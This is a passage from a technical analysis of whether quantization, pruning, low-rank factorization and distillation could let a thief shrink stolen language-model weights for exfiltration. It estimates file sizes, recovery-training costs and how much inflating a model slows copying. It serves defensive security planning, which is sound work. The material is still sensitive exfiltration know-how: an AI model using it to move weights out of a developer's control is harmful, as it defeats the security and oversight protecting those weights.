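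The two larger models' multiple-choice scores barely change at 2 bits, but these tests are too insensitive to show much. On the tests that Tseng and colleagues used, the original 70B model scores lower than the original 8B model, although it predicts text far better. Perplexity shows more damage, nearly doubling for the 405B model. The original 405B model's perplexity of 1.70 is so low that it has probably memorized much of the test text, so part of the damage at 2 bits may be the loss of that memorized text.

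These figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra size survives quantization. The 2-bit 405B model takes up about 100 gigabytes and has a perplexity of 3.29, while the 4-bit 70B model takes up 35 gigabytes and has a perplexity of 3.67. The larger model still predicts better, so a thief who wanted only the smaller model's performance could compress the larger one further. By this measure the net size gain G is at most about 3, although the larger model has nearly six times as many parameters. This is at best an indication, because Meta trained the 405B model to be more capable and didn't inflate it for size.

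Quantization lowers scores much more on tasks that require the model to write out an answer. Sukthanker and colleagues compressed two dense models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B, to about 2 bits. With ordinary grids and no retraining, both models did no better than random guessing on question answering and scored zero on a combined test of school mathematics and programming. With YAQA, both kept 89% of their question-answering score, but on mathematics and programming Phi-4-mini kept 51% and Llama 62%.

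Even those figures depended on choosing suitable calibration data. Phi-4-mini scored 73.2 out of 100 on mathematics and programming before compression, but only 12.2 after compression calibrated on ordinary web text. Calibrating on reasoning text instead gave 37.4, but lowered the question-answering score by about five points. Recovery training that adjusted only the codebook then raised the mathematics and programming score to about 50. Someone who knows what they want the model for can therefore preserve more of that ability, but the compressed model may be worse at other tasks.

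Most results at around 1 bit come from smaller or older models. Gu and colleagues report that Llama-2-13B lost 3.1% of its accuracy on simple tests at 0.8 bits. In *HBLLM*, Chen, Ye and Jiang (2025) compressed the same model to 1.08 bits, with a perplexity of 6.71. *QTIP* gives 4.57 for the uncompressed model, though the two tests may have used different lengths of text. *QTIP* also notes that Llama 3 was harder to quantize than Llama 2, so results on old models may be too optimistic for new ones.

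In *ShamAN-Q*, Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026) improved on NanoQuant and tested their method on Qwen3, a newer model family from Alibaba. Their results suggest that at very low precision, a smaller model compressed less can outperform a larger one compressed more. At 0.55 bits, the quantized layers of the 8-billion-parameter model take up roughly half a gigabyte, about as much as those of the 4-billion-parameter model at 1 bit. But the larger model had a perplexity of 18.2 and an average test score of 41%, while the smaller one had 13.8 and 46%. At higher precision, the larger model does better. For example, Llama 3.1 70B at 2 bits is about the same size as the uncompressed 8B model and predicts text much better.

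If the original model can be compressed to 2 bits per parameter, a version with ten times as many parameters would have to reach 0.2 bits per parameter to be equally small. Quantization alone badly damages ordinary dense models well before that point. A deliberately inflated model might tolerate more compression, but none of these experiments used one.

The bit count in a method's description can also be misleading. Chong and colleagues point out that earlier methods described as 1-bit store 2 to 3 bits per weight once their scaling factors are counted. In *LittleBit*, Lee, Kim and colleagues reach 0.1 bits per weight on Llama-2-13B, which would make the file 160 times smaller, but it shrinks only about 31 times, to just under 0.9 gigabytes, presumably because parts such as the token tables stay at higher precision. Those parts make up a smaller share of a very large model, and a thief could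 compress them too, but S has to include everything in the file.

### Training at low precision

Some of the most impressive low-bit models were trained that way rather than compressed from 16-bit models. In quantization-aware training (QAT), the model learns with its weights restricted to a few levels, so it can find a solution that works with those levels. This makes a large difference at 1 bit. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) leaves models compressed after training out of its main comparison because they are much worse than models trained at 1 bit.

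Chong and colleagues note, however, that existing methods for training sign-based models need hundreds of millions or billions of tokens and several GPUs for days, which has kept researchers from applying them to models with 70 billion parameters. NanoQuant, which works on the finished weights, made Llama-2-70B 24 times smaller in 13 hours on one H100 GPU. Better starting points are also reducing the amount of training needed. *LC-QAT* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that a codebook has already compressed to 2 bits, and it outperforms earlier training methods with 0.1% to 10% of the data.

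QAT also makes a model drift from the original. Tseng and colleagues compared their method, YAQA, with Google's own 4-bit version of Gemma 3 12B, which they estimate used about 100 times as much data. Google's version scored slightly higher than the original model on standard tests, but its predictions differed more from the original's than the YAQA version's did. That may not matter to a thief, because a different model with the same abilities is just as useful, provided that someone has the computing power to train it.

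A thief can shrink a model by less if its developer already trains or serves it at low precision. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, uses 4-bit weights. A 4-bit file is a quarter the size of a 16-bit one, so a thief who gets it down to 1 bit shrinks it by a factor of 4, not 16. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) found that for a fixed amount of memory, it is generally better to train a model with more parameters and fewer bits for each. A model with four times as many parameters at a quarter of the precision is no larger on disk, so a developer who wants a file that takes longer to copy can't rely on the parameter count alone.

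### Compressing to serve and compressing to move

Nearly all quantization researchers assume that the model will run in its compressed form. To produce each token, the processor has to read the weights from memory and decode them into usable numbers, so decoding has to be very fast. This rules out many encodings that would make the file smaller.

Large codebooks, for example, can slow a model down. AQLM, a codebook method from 2024, uses one too big for the processor's fastest memory. *QTIP* reports that Llama-2-70B at 2 bits produced 8.8 tokens a second with AQLM and 23.5 with QTIP on the same graphics card. Kurtić and colleagues consider codebook formats inefficient whenever a server handles more than one request at a time, which is how companies normally serve models. *UniSVQ* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more regular codebook designed to reduce this overhead. *CurveTQ*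 (2026) compares its code only with others of the fast-decoding type that QTIP uses.

Someone who only needs to move the file has no such constraint. They can decode it once at the destination, even if that takes days, and then run the model with ordinary 16-bit weights. The codebook's size matters only because it adds to the size of the file.

Recovery training differs even more. *CurveTQ* reports that further training after quantization helps more at 2 bits than switching between any two codes. That training is tightly restricted when the model has to stay compressed. Sukthanker and colleagues, for example, adjust only the codebook and leave every weight assigned to the same entry, since changing the weights freely would undo the compression. A thief who has already moved the file has no reason to keep the model small, and can restore all the weights to full precision and train every one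 of them on public text without adding to the amount of data that had to leave the data center.

Recovery training for serving often uses the original model as a teacher, but a thief can't do this because the original is still on the developer's machines. The thief has to rely on ordinary training text or some other model. Full recovery training also takes a lot of hardware. Sukthanker and colleagues count about 12 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need 12 terabytes, which would fill 150 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before any working space. Inflating the model tenfold would raise this to 1,500 processors.

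Quantization takes comparatively little computing time: 13 hours for Llama-2-70B. Greenblatt's objection to distillation on the developer's machines therefore applies much less to quantization.

### Recovery after extreme compression

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further a model can be compressed when slow decompression and full recovery training are acceptable. They used Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, two small models from Alibaba.

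They split each weight matrix into small groups and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to build a codebook that approximated the weights. They then subtracted the approximation from the original weights and compressed the remainder with another codebook, for up to four rounds, and added a scaling factor for each group. After restoring the weights to full size, they trained the 1.5B model on 1 billion tokens of general text and examples of instructions with answers, about 0.01% of the 7 trillion tokens in Qwen2's original training. They trained the 7B model on only 50 million tokens.

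| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than 16-bit | MMLU | Loss on web text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5 | 3.22 |

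The result at 1.15 bits is remarkable because the same model, compressed to that size with AQLM, which Brown and colleagues used for comparison, scored 23.5, no better than the 25 expected from guessing among four options. The knowledge must have been in the compressed file rather than learned in the recovery training, because a model with random weights scored only 25.6 when Brown and colleagues gave it the same training.

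Random guessing scores about 25, so the points above 25 better measure how much ability a model kept. The 1.5B model kept 95% of those points at 1.15 bits and 74% at 0.58 bits. The 7B model kept 80% at 2.26 bits and only 52% at 1.52 bits. On the 7B model, AQLM did about as well as the new method at 2.26 and 3.01 bits (60.3 and 65.6). The new method had an advantage only at the lowest setting, where AQLM scored 34.0.

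Brown and colleagues summarize their findings as compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The lower figure is close to their measured result of 1.15 bits, which is about 14 times smaller than 16 bits. But the trade-off was not minimal at 28 times, where the 1.5B model had already lost a quarter of its MMLU points above chance. An earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed only "up to 16×".

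The evidence for 100-fold compression, which would require 0.16 bits per parameter, far below anything in the table, is much weaker. It comes from Llama-3-70B, whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals down to 0.1 bits, but Brown and colleagues did not run full evaluations on that model. For weights that look random, a tenth of a bit leaves at least 87% of the squared error, so either the weights of Llama-3-70B have a great deal of structure or a small average error in the weights is a poor guide to whether the model still works. Tests on Pythia-70M, a tiny research model, are inconclusive because the paper puts the drop in performance at around 0.1 bits in the main text but at 0.5 to 0.6 bits in a figure caption.

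Comparing the two Qwen2 models at equal performance comes closer to the question of inflation. At 1.15 bits, the 1.5B model takes up about 0.2 gigabytes and scores 54.9 on MMLU. To reach the same score, the 7B model would need between 1.52 and 2.26 bits, or roughly 1.3 to 2 gigabytes. That file is six to nine times as large, although the 7B model has less than five times as many parameters. In this experiment, compression widened the relative size gap between the models, in contrast to the estimate from the Llama models.

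But the larger model received only 0.007 tokens of recovery training per parameter, about a hundredth of the smaller model's 0.67. With as many tokens per parameter, the 7B model would probably have recovered more at 1.52 bits, and the gap would have been smaller. The cost of repairing a large model also depends on how recovery training scales with size. If 1 billion tokens is enough for any model, repairing even a huge one is cheap. If the requirement is 0.67 tokens per parameter, a dense trillion-parameter model needs 670 billion tokens, about 3% of the 20 trillion that Chinchilla training would use. A government or a large company could afford that, but most others could not.

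A determined thief could probably get better results than these experiments did. Brown and colleagues chose their compression settings by how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, without considering which errors affect the model's predictions. YAQA and similar methods take those effects into account, and their advantage is greatest at low bit rates. A stronger test would combine these methods with recovery training of all the weights on a much larger budget.

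### What multiple-choice scores miss

The losses in the table above show more damage than the MMLU scores do. At 1.15 bits, the 1.5B model's MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points, but its loss on web text rose by 0.41 nats, which multiplies its perplexity by 1.5. At 0.58 bits, perplexity was 2.7 times as high as before. MMLU questions are multiple choice, with four options, so a model can become much less certain overall and still rank the right answer first.

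A compressed model can keep nearly the same score while changing many of its answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counted how many MMLU answers switched between right and wrong after compression. Three different 4-bit versions of the chat model Llama-2-70B lost less than one point of accuracy, but 6% to 8% of their answers switched, because the gains and losses nearly canceled out. The compressed model is therefore less similar to the original than its score suggests, though it may be just as useful to a thief even if it gets different questions right.

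Long reasoning is more sensitive to quantization, because the model has to build on its own earlier output. Sukthanker and colleagues tested a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model at about 2 bits. Its best 2-bit version matched the original on short mathematics and programming tasks, but on difficult competition problems that required long reasoning, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 40.5%, and the model often got stuck repeating itself. A setting that discourages repetition, which doesn't increase file size, raised the compressed model's accuracy to 63.4%, but it also raised the original's to 77.1%, leaving a gap of almost 14 points.

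Long inputs cause fewer difficulties at 4 bits. Kurtić and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and quantizing it to 4 bits lowered its average score from 83.3 to 82.2. Similar tests at 1 bit would be more relevant to theft, but experiments at that precision mostly use short questions and perplexity.

Rare facts should be among the hardest things to keep in a small file. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters at 2 to 8 bits. Accuracy on trivia questions from TriviaQA rose steadily with the total number of bits in the model, which fits Li's argument that facts take up space. TriviaQA mostly covers facts that many people know, so a test of obscure ones would probably show larger losses. Recovery training on a billion tokens of general text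 probably wouldn't restore a fact that appeared only a few times in trillions of tokens of training data.

A thief may most want a model for agentic work, in which it uses tools and carries out a task over many steps, but none of the compression experiments described here tested this. Small losses could add up quickly. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, it completes the task without a mistake 37% of the time. If compression lowers the rate to 98% per step, that falls to 13%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which reduces the effect, but a model that is more likely to repeat itself is also less likely to recover. A thief who wanted a capable software agent might therefore need to take 3 or 4 bits per parameter, even though 1 or 2 bits per parameter would be enough to do well on an exam.

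## How much can pruning and low-rank factorization remove?

Pruning and low-rank factorization reduce how many numbers the file has to contain, whereas quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. If a small fraction of a dense model's weights provided most of its capability, a thief could take only those weights.

Experiments on ordinary dense models have not found such a core. A model can lose half its weights and still do fairly well on multiple-choice tests, but it often gets much worse at mathematics, and recovering the lost ability takes a lot of training. Quantizing the model to the same file size usually preserves more of its ability.

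### Removing individual weights

A small weight can matter a great deal if its input is usually large, so the obvious approach of deleting the weights closest to zero can remove important ones. Two methods from 2023, Wanda and SparseGPT, account for this by running calibration data through the model and recording each layer's inputs.

Wanda gives every weight the score

score = |w| × ‖x‖

where w is the weight and ‖x‖ measures the typical size of its input. A weight of 0.5 with an input of about 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 with an input of about 2 scores 0.2, so Wanda deletes the larger weight first. To halve a model, it deletes the lower-scoring half of each row in a matrix and leaves the other weights as they are.

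SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones, much as GPTQ does when it rounds. Its score is

score = w² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

where X contains the sampled inputs, j is the position of the weight's own input, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The denominator is large when the other inputs can stand in for input j, which makes the weight cheap to remove. If two inputs are always equal and both have weights of 0.4, for example, SparseGPT can delete one weight and raise the other to 0.8 without changing the output.

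In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with coarser ones that delete whole layers or channels (rows or columns of the weight matrices). They halved Llama-3.1-8B with each method and tested the resulting models before any retraining. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and the average score on eight multiple-choice tests, where random guessing scores about 34%.

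| Unit of removal | Method | Perplexity | Multiple-choice average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | 5.8 | 74.0 |
| Individual weights | SparseGPT | 8.8 | 67.5 |
| Individual weights | Wanda | 9.3 | 67.0 |
| Two of every four weights | SparseGPT | 15.0 | 59.4 |
| Channels | FLAP | 34.2 | 42.3 |
| Channels | Minitron (width) | 182 | 37.9 |
| Layers | Minitron (depth) | 600 | 35.4 |

Pruning in smaller units does less damage because the method can keep important weights wherever they are. The model kept about 84% of its above-chance score when pruned with SparseGPT, but did little better than guessing when the researchers removed half of its layers.

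Multiple-choice tests again make the damage look smaller than it is. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested the chat version of the same model on MMLU and two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH-500.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 76.8 | 30.2 | – |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 61.4 | 71.6 | 19.8 | 10 minutes |
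| SparseGPT, half of the weights | 48.3 | 36.9 | 8.4 | 4 minutes |
| Wanda, half of the weights | 40.6 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 41 seconds |

The model with 4-bit weights is much better than either pruned model, and its file is smaller. However, how much pruning hurts performance depends on the model. After SparseGPT removed half of Qwen2.5-7B's weights, its GSM8K score fell only from 86.7 to 74.9, but its MATH-500 score fell from 75.6 to 43.2.

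How much ability a pruned model keeps also depends on the sample text used in pruning. When von Rad and colleagues replaced ordinary web text with mathematics and science problems, the pruned Llama model's GSM8K score rose from 36.9 to 55. A thief who mainly wanted mathematical ability could therefore keep more of it without enlarging the file, though still less than 4-bit quantization keeps.

### Recording which weights survived

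The pruned files in that comparison were as large as the original, 15 gigabytes, because an ordinary file format stores each zero as a full 16-bit number. A compact format would omit the zeros but would have to record the position of each remaining weight.

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries and takes up 33.6 megabytes at 16 bits each. Pruning half of them leaves 16.8 megabytes of weights, but their positions must also be stored. The simplest way is to use one bit per entry, 1 for a kept weight and 0 for a deleted one, which adds 2.1 megabytes. If the kept weights follow no pattern, no other encoding is smaller on average. The total is 18.9 megabytes, or 56% of the original size.

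In general, if a thief removes a share p of the weights and stores the rest at q bits each, the cost per original parameter is

b = (1 − p) × q + H(p)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the cost of the positions. For p = 0.5 it is exactly 1 bit. That is minor next to 16-bit weights, but it cancels much of the saving once quantization has made the weights small:

| Bits per surviving weight | b with all weights | b with half of them | Saving from pruning |
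|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 9 | 44% |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | None |

When each weight is stored in 2 bits, pruning half the weights damages the model without making the file smaller. A 2-bit grid with a level at zero can already represent a deleted weight, so recording the positions of deleted weights separately doesn't help.

A regular pattern of deletions takes fewer bits to record. If exactly two of every four weights survive, there are only six possible arrangements, so recording the pattern takes 0.65 bits per weight instead of 1. But the restriction roughly tripled the increase in perplexity. With SparseGPT, perplexity rose from 5.8 to 15.0 with the restriction and to 8.8 without it. Removing whole channels or layers takes almost no bits to record but damages the model much more.

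Positions also limit what a thief could gain from pruning an inflated model. Suppose a developer inflates a model tenfold, and a thief can delete 90% of the weights with no loss at all. With the survivors at 4 bits, the weights cost 0.4 bits per parameter and their positions cost 0.47, so b is 0.87. If the original model also compresses to 4 bits, then

G = 10 × 0.87 / 4 ≈ 2.2

The enlarged model would still take about twice as long to copy, even though 90% of its weights were useless, because the useful ones were scattered. If the useless weights filled whole channels or layers, the thief could avoid nearly all of the extra copying time, and G would fall to about 1.

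### Removing whole layers

A language model passes lists of numbers through dozens of layers, each of which adds a correction to the numbers it receives. The model therefore still runs if someone removes a layer, although its predictions may get worse. In 2024, Gromov and colleagues argued in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that many of the later layers are redundant. In several papers, including theirs, models kept over 80% of their multiple-choice accuracy after losing 20% to 25% of their layers.

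Later work found that this redundancy depends heavily on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then retrained each pruned model on answers the full model had written. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that require a written answer, such as mathematics and programming.

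The researchers also tried more favorable conditions, retraining all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own practice problems. Retraining raised the share of test problems the pruned Llama model solved from 0.9% to up to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the full model. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% for the full model, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

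Part of the explanation is that the pruned models could no longer do basic arithmetic. One of them multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. To test arithmetic separately from the ability to write a long solution, Shrestha and colleagues asked for single-digit answers to questions such as (7 + 5) − 6. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered to 51.1% with retraining. The pruned models also lost track of parentheses when they wrote code.

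Removing some single layers had little effect, while removing others sharply reduced performance in mathematics or programming. The sensitive layers differed between models and between tasks, and summarization was mostly unaffected. A thief who knew which layers were expendable could therefore drop a few with little damage, but this would save little space. Dropping two of 32 layers shrinks the layers' share of the file by about 6%, compared with about 50% for storing their weights in 8 bits instead of 16.

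### Low-rank factorization

Low-rank factorization also produces smaller matrices with no positions to record. It usually relies on singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of pieces, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Each piece has a singular value, which measures its size. Keeping the r largest pieces gives the rank-r matrix closest to the original.

For an m-by-n matrix, the r columns and r rows contain r(m + n) numbers in total. This is fewer than the original mn only if

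r < mn / (m + n)

Low-rank factorization splits a matrix into components, keeps r of them, and stores those as two smaller matrices. *AA-SVD* (2026) gives the compressed size of an m-by-n matrix as r(m + n) / mn of the original. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 4,096 components, and factorization saves no space until r drops below 2,048. Halving the matrix requires r = 1,024, which means discarding three quarters of the components.

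That works well if a few pieces are much larger than the others, as in a matrix of rank 10. When the singular values decline slowly, each discarded piece takes a noticeable part of the matrix with it. A matrix of independent random numbers shows how large the difference from quantization can be. Random matrix theory gives the squared error from low-rank factorization, and the formula 2^(−2b) gives the minimum for quantization:

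| Share of 16-bit size | Rank | Error from low rank | Bits per weight | Minimum error from quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,024 | 38% | 8 | 0.002% |
| 1/4 | 512 | 62% | 4 | 0.4% |

The last bits of a 16-bit weight carry almost no useful precision, so quantization can drop them with little loss of accuracy. Factorization keeps those bits and discards whole directions of the matrix. Trained matrices have more structure than random ones, so their low-rank errors are smaller, but factorization still produces much larger errors than quantization. Current methods reduce the difference by using the layer's typical inputs to choose which pieces to keep, so that they preserve the layer's output rather than the matrix itself.

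Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LowRankArena* that some papers overstate what factorization saves by combining it with quantization and reporting the total saving as if it came from factorization alone. They tested five methods under the same conditions, with every number at its original precision and no recovery training.

MoDeGPT was the best method on Llama-3.1-8B. When it reduced the factorized layers to 80% of their original size, perplexity on web text rose from 9.1 to 17.7, and the average multiple-choice score fell from 71.6 to 59.0, where guessing gives 35.7. At 60%, perplexity was 51.8 and the score was 50.4. Two of the other methods had perplexities above 1,000 even at 80%. The best method varied from model to model, so the figures for MoDeGPT don't apply generally.

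Models compressed to 80% of their original size lost most of their math accuracy. Even with the best method for each model, the GSM8K score fell from 76.7% to 4.7% on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.3% to 31.8% on Qwen3-8B. A file at 80% of the original size uses 12.8 bits per original parameter, while GPTQ kept more than 90% of the Llama model's GSM8K score at 4 bits.

Newer methods may do better. *Swift-SVD* (2026), for example, reports consistently outperforming earlier low-rank methods, but Shao and colleagues did not test it. Recovery training would also help. But pruning and low-rank factorization would still have to improve enormously to match 4-bit quantization on an ordinary dense model.

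An inflated model might be easier to compress. If a developer widened its matrices without giving them more to learn, the added pieces could be small, and SVD would find them in minutes. The results on ordinary models show only that low rank is uncommon when developers want the most capability from their parameters.

### Retraining a pruned model

A model that performs very badly right after pruning may still be a good starting point for training. Xu and colleagues halved one model by removing channels, which raised its perplexity from 9 to more than 36,000. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, its perplexity was back to 9. A thief can do this retraining after stealing the pruned model, so the model's score right after pruning is a poor guide to its value.

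The same researchers measured how much of the benefit came from the inherited weights. They removed channels from Llama-3.1-8B until it had 4.5 billion parameters and retrained it on ordinary text. For comparison, they trained a model of the same shape from random weights on the same text. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where the original model scored 5.8.

| Training tokens | From random weights | From pruned weights |
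|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 19.3 | 8.5 |
| 50 billion | 11.2 | 7.5 |
| 250 billion | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| 500 billion | 8.2 | 7.0 |

With 10 billion tokens, the pruned model did slightly better than the new model did with 250 billion. Its advantage was smaller on the text collection that both models trained on, where its result at 10 billion tokens fell between the new model's results at 50 billion and 250 billion. Inheriting weights therefore reduced the training needed by a factor of somewhere between 5 and 25.

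The advantage shrank as the researchers removed more of the model. They repeated the comparison with a model of the same design that they had trained on 200 billion tokens. When they kept only two of its 32 layers and retrained for 50 billion tokens, the result was no better than starting from random weights. When they instead removed channels to reach a similar size, the model kept an advantage of about five points on the multiple-choice tests.

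Even after long retraining, pruning compares poorly with quantization. The halved Llama model, stored at 16 bits per parameter, takes up 9 bits for each of the original parameters. After retraining on 500 billion tokens, its perplexity was still 21% above the original's. Tseng and colleagues' 2-bit version of the same model is less than a quarter the size of the pruned one, and its perplexity rose by only 17%.

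An undertrained model was easier to prune by half. Xu and colleagues trained a model on 25 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio, and it averaged 68.6 on the multiple-choice tests. After they removed half of its weights with Wanda and retrained it on 50 billion more tokens, it averaged 68.1. The extra training slightly favors the pruned model, but the result suggests that parameters added without more training data may be easy to prune away.

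### Pruning with distillation

Distillation can make the retraining more effective, because the full model's predictions contain more information than plain text does. NVIDIA's Minitron method removes layers or channels and then trains the smaller model to imitate the original. Low-Rank Clone, a 2025 method, doesn't delete channels outright but learns how to condense the original's weights into smaller matrices while it distills. Von Rad and colleagues tested models that both methods had produced:

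| Original and smaller model | Parameters | Distillation tokens | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Minitron (depth) | 8 to 4.5 billion | 94 billion | 61.4 to 60.9 | 76.8 to 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Minitron (width) | 8 to 4.5 billion | 94 billion | 61.4 to 58.0 | 76.8 to 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Low-Rank Clone | 7 to 4 billion | 20 billion | 71.8 to 64.5 | 86.7 to 64.3 |

The Minitron models nearly matched the original on MMLU but scored much lower on mathematics. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the original Llama had been trained for chat and at least the public depth version of Minitron had not. NVIDIA reported better results after further training on mathematics, code and instructions.

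Shrestha and colleagues allowed for this by giving the depth version some extra training and comparing it with the Llama base model. The depth version kept 49% of the base model's GSM8K score and 34% of its score on a programming test. It was still worse at the single-digit arithmetic questions after nearly 100 billion tokens of distillation.

*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies this approach to a Polish-language model, and *Minitron-SSM* (2025) uses it to shrink NVIDIA's Nemotron-H from 8 billion parameters to 4 billion. The shrinking took 380 billion tokens, while the original was trained on 15 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes two. Distilling the smaller model therefore took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, including running the larger model as a teacher. Training a 4-billion-parameter model from scratch on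 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²³, about 24 times as many.

That is a good trade for a company that owns the original, but a thief would have to run the distillation on the developer's machines, where the teacher is. Von Rad and colleagues estimate that each Minitron model, made from an original with only 8 billion parameters, took 120 to 140 hours on the equivalent of 256 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each (20,480 gigabytes in total).

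The compute needed to shrink a model grows with its size, but how fast is uncertain. Suppose a thief wanted to halve a dense trillion-parameter model, whose Chinchilla-optimal training would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If 94 billion tokens of distillation were enough at any size, distillation would take about 0.4% of the training compute. At Low-Rank Clone's ratio of 5 tokens per remaining parameter it would take about 10%, and at Minitron's ratio of 21 it would take more than 40%. At either ratio, distillation would tie up a large part of a developer's computing capacity for weeks or months, as Greenblatt expected of distillation in general.

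Pruning alone takes minutes, so a thief would do better to prune or quantize the weights first and retrain the smaller model elsewhere. The retrained model would be of somewhat lower quality because the thief wouldn't have the original model to use as a teacher.

### Combining the methods

Pruning half of a model's individual weights and storing the rest at 4 bits makes the file 5.3 times smaller than at 16 bits, not eight times smaller, because the file must also record which weights remain. That record raises the average from 2 bits per parameter to 3.

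Any measure of the reduction also has to account for lost capability. In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) trained small models with compressed weights from the start and measured the worth of each compressed parameter. A 4-bit parameter was worth 0.92 of a 16-bit one, and a 2-bit parameter was worth 0.70. When half of a model's weights were zero, each parameter was worth 0.87 of one in an uncompressed model. Multiplying the reduction in size by the parameter's worth gives the real gain, which is how many times smaller the file is than that of an uncompressed model with the same loss.

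Frantar and colleagues did not count the space needed to store the positions of the remaining weights, so the table adds it. They also did not test pruning and quantization together. For formats that combine the two, the table multiplies their separate values, on the assumption that the two kinds of damage are independent.

| Format | Value per parameter | Bits per parameter | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
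| Half of the weights, 16 bits | 0.87 | 9 | 1.5 |
| All weights, 4 bits | 0.92 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Half of the weights, 4 bits | 0.80 | 3 | 4.3 |
| All weights, 2 bits | 0.70 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Half of the weights, 2 bits | 0.61 | 2 | 4.9 |

Pruning improves the 4-bit model slightly, but plain 2-bit quantization beats both combinations. These models were trained with compressed weights, so the values would be lower for a model compressed after training.

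Removing whole channels or layers avoids having to store the positions of the remaining weights, so the reductions in file size from pruning and quantization multiply. For example, a Minitron model with 4-bit weights would use 2.25 bits per parameter of the original model. The damage from each method is still unlikely to be independent, because each uses up redundancy that the others rely on.

Han, Hu and Shen (2026), in *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression*, observed this kind of interference in July 2026. They shrank Llama-3.1-8B with low-rank factorization and channel pruning, and then added small components that let individual tokens skip layers. Skipping saves computation but does not make the file smaller. They define sparsity as the share of computation that both measures remove together:

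sparsity = 1 − (1 − s_p) × (1 − s_t)

where s_p is the share of parameters removed and s_t is the share of computation that tokens skip.

With the reduction split evenly, the model lost only about 10% of its performance on multiple-choice tests of language understanding up to 30% sparsity, and another 25% between 30% and 60%. Its ability to predict text declined much earlier, falling to about 70% of the original level at 30% sparsity. Pruning parameters alone did worse. Performance on the understanding tests began to fall sharply at around 20% sparsity, and text prediction fell to 56% of the original level at 30% sparsity.

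The 30% figure can easily overstate how much a thief can shrink the file. At an even split, 30% sparsity removes only about 16% of the parameters, so the file shrinks by the same percentage.

Han and colleagues measured the interference by comparing the full model with a version that had lost 10% of its parameters. Without any skipping, the pruned version averaged 69.5 on the understanding tests, or 95% of the full model's 72.8. If pruning and skipping did independent damage, that ratio would have stayed near 95% as skipping increased. But when tokens skipped half of the computation, the pruned model scored 41.2 and the full model 49.1, a ratio of 84%. Guessing gives about 36 on these tests, so at that level of skipping, pruning removed more than half of the full model's points above chance.

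## Do mixture-of-experts models shrink more easily than dense ones?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can grow with little extra computation per token, so it is the most likely choice for a developer who wants a bigger file at an acceptable cost. But the extra parameters are split into thousands of separate blocks, and a thief may be able to steal the model without copying many of those blocks.

### Experts and routers

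Most layers of an MoE model contain a set of small networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the experts with the highest scores, often eight, process the token. The layer then adds up their outputs:

output = g₁ × f₁(x) + g₂ × f₂(x) + …

Here x is the list of numbers representing the token, f₁(x) is the output of the first selected expert, and g₁ is its gate, the weight the router gives that output. If the router selects two experts with gates of 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 70% of the first output plus 30% of the second. File size depends on the total number of parameters, while computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, those used for that token.

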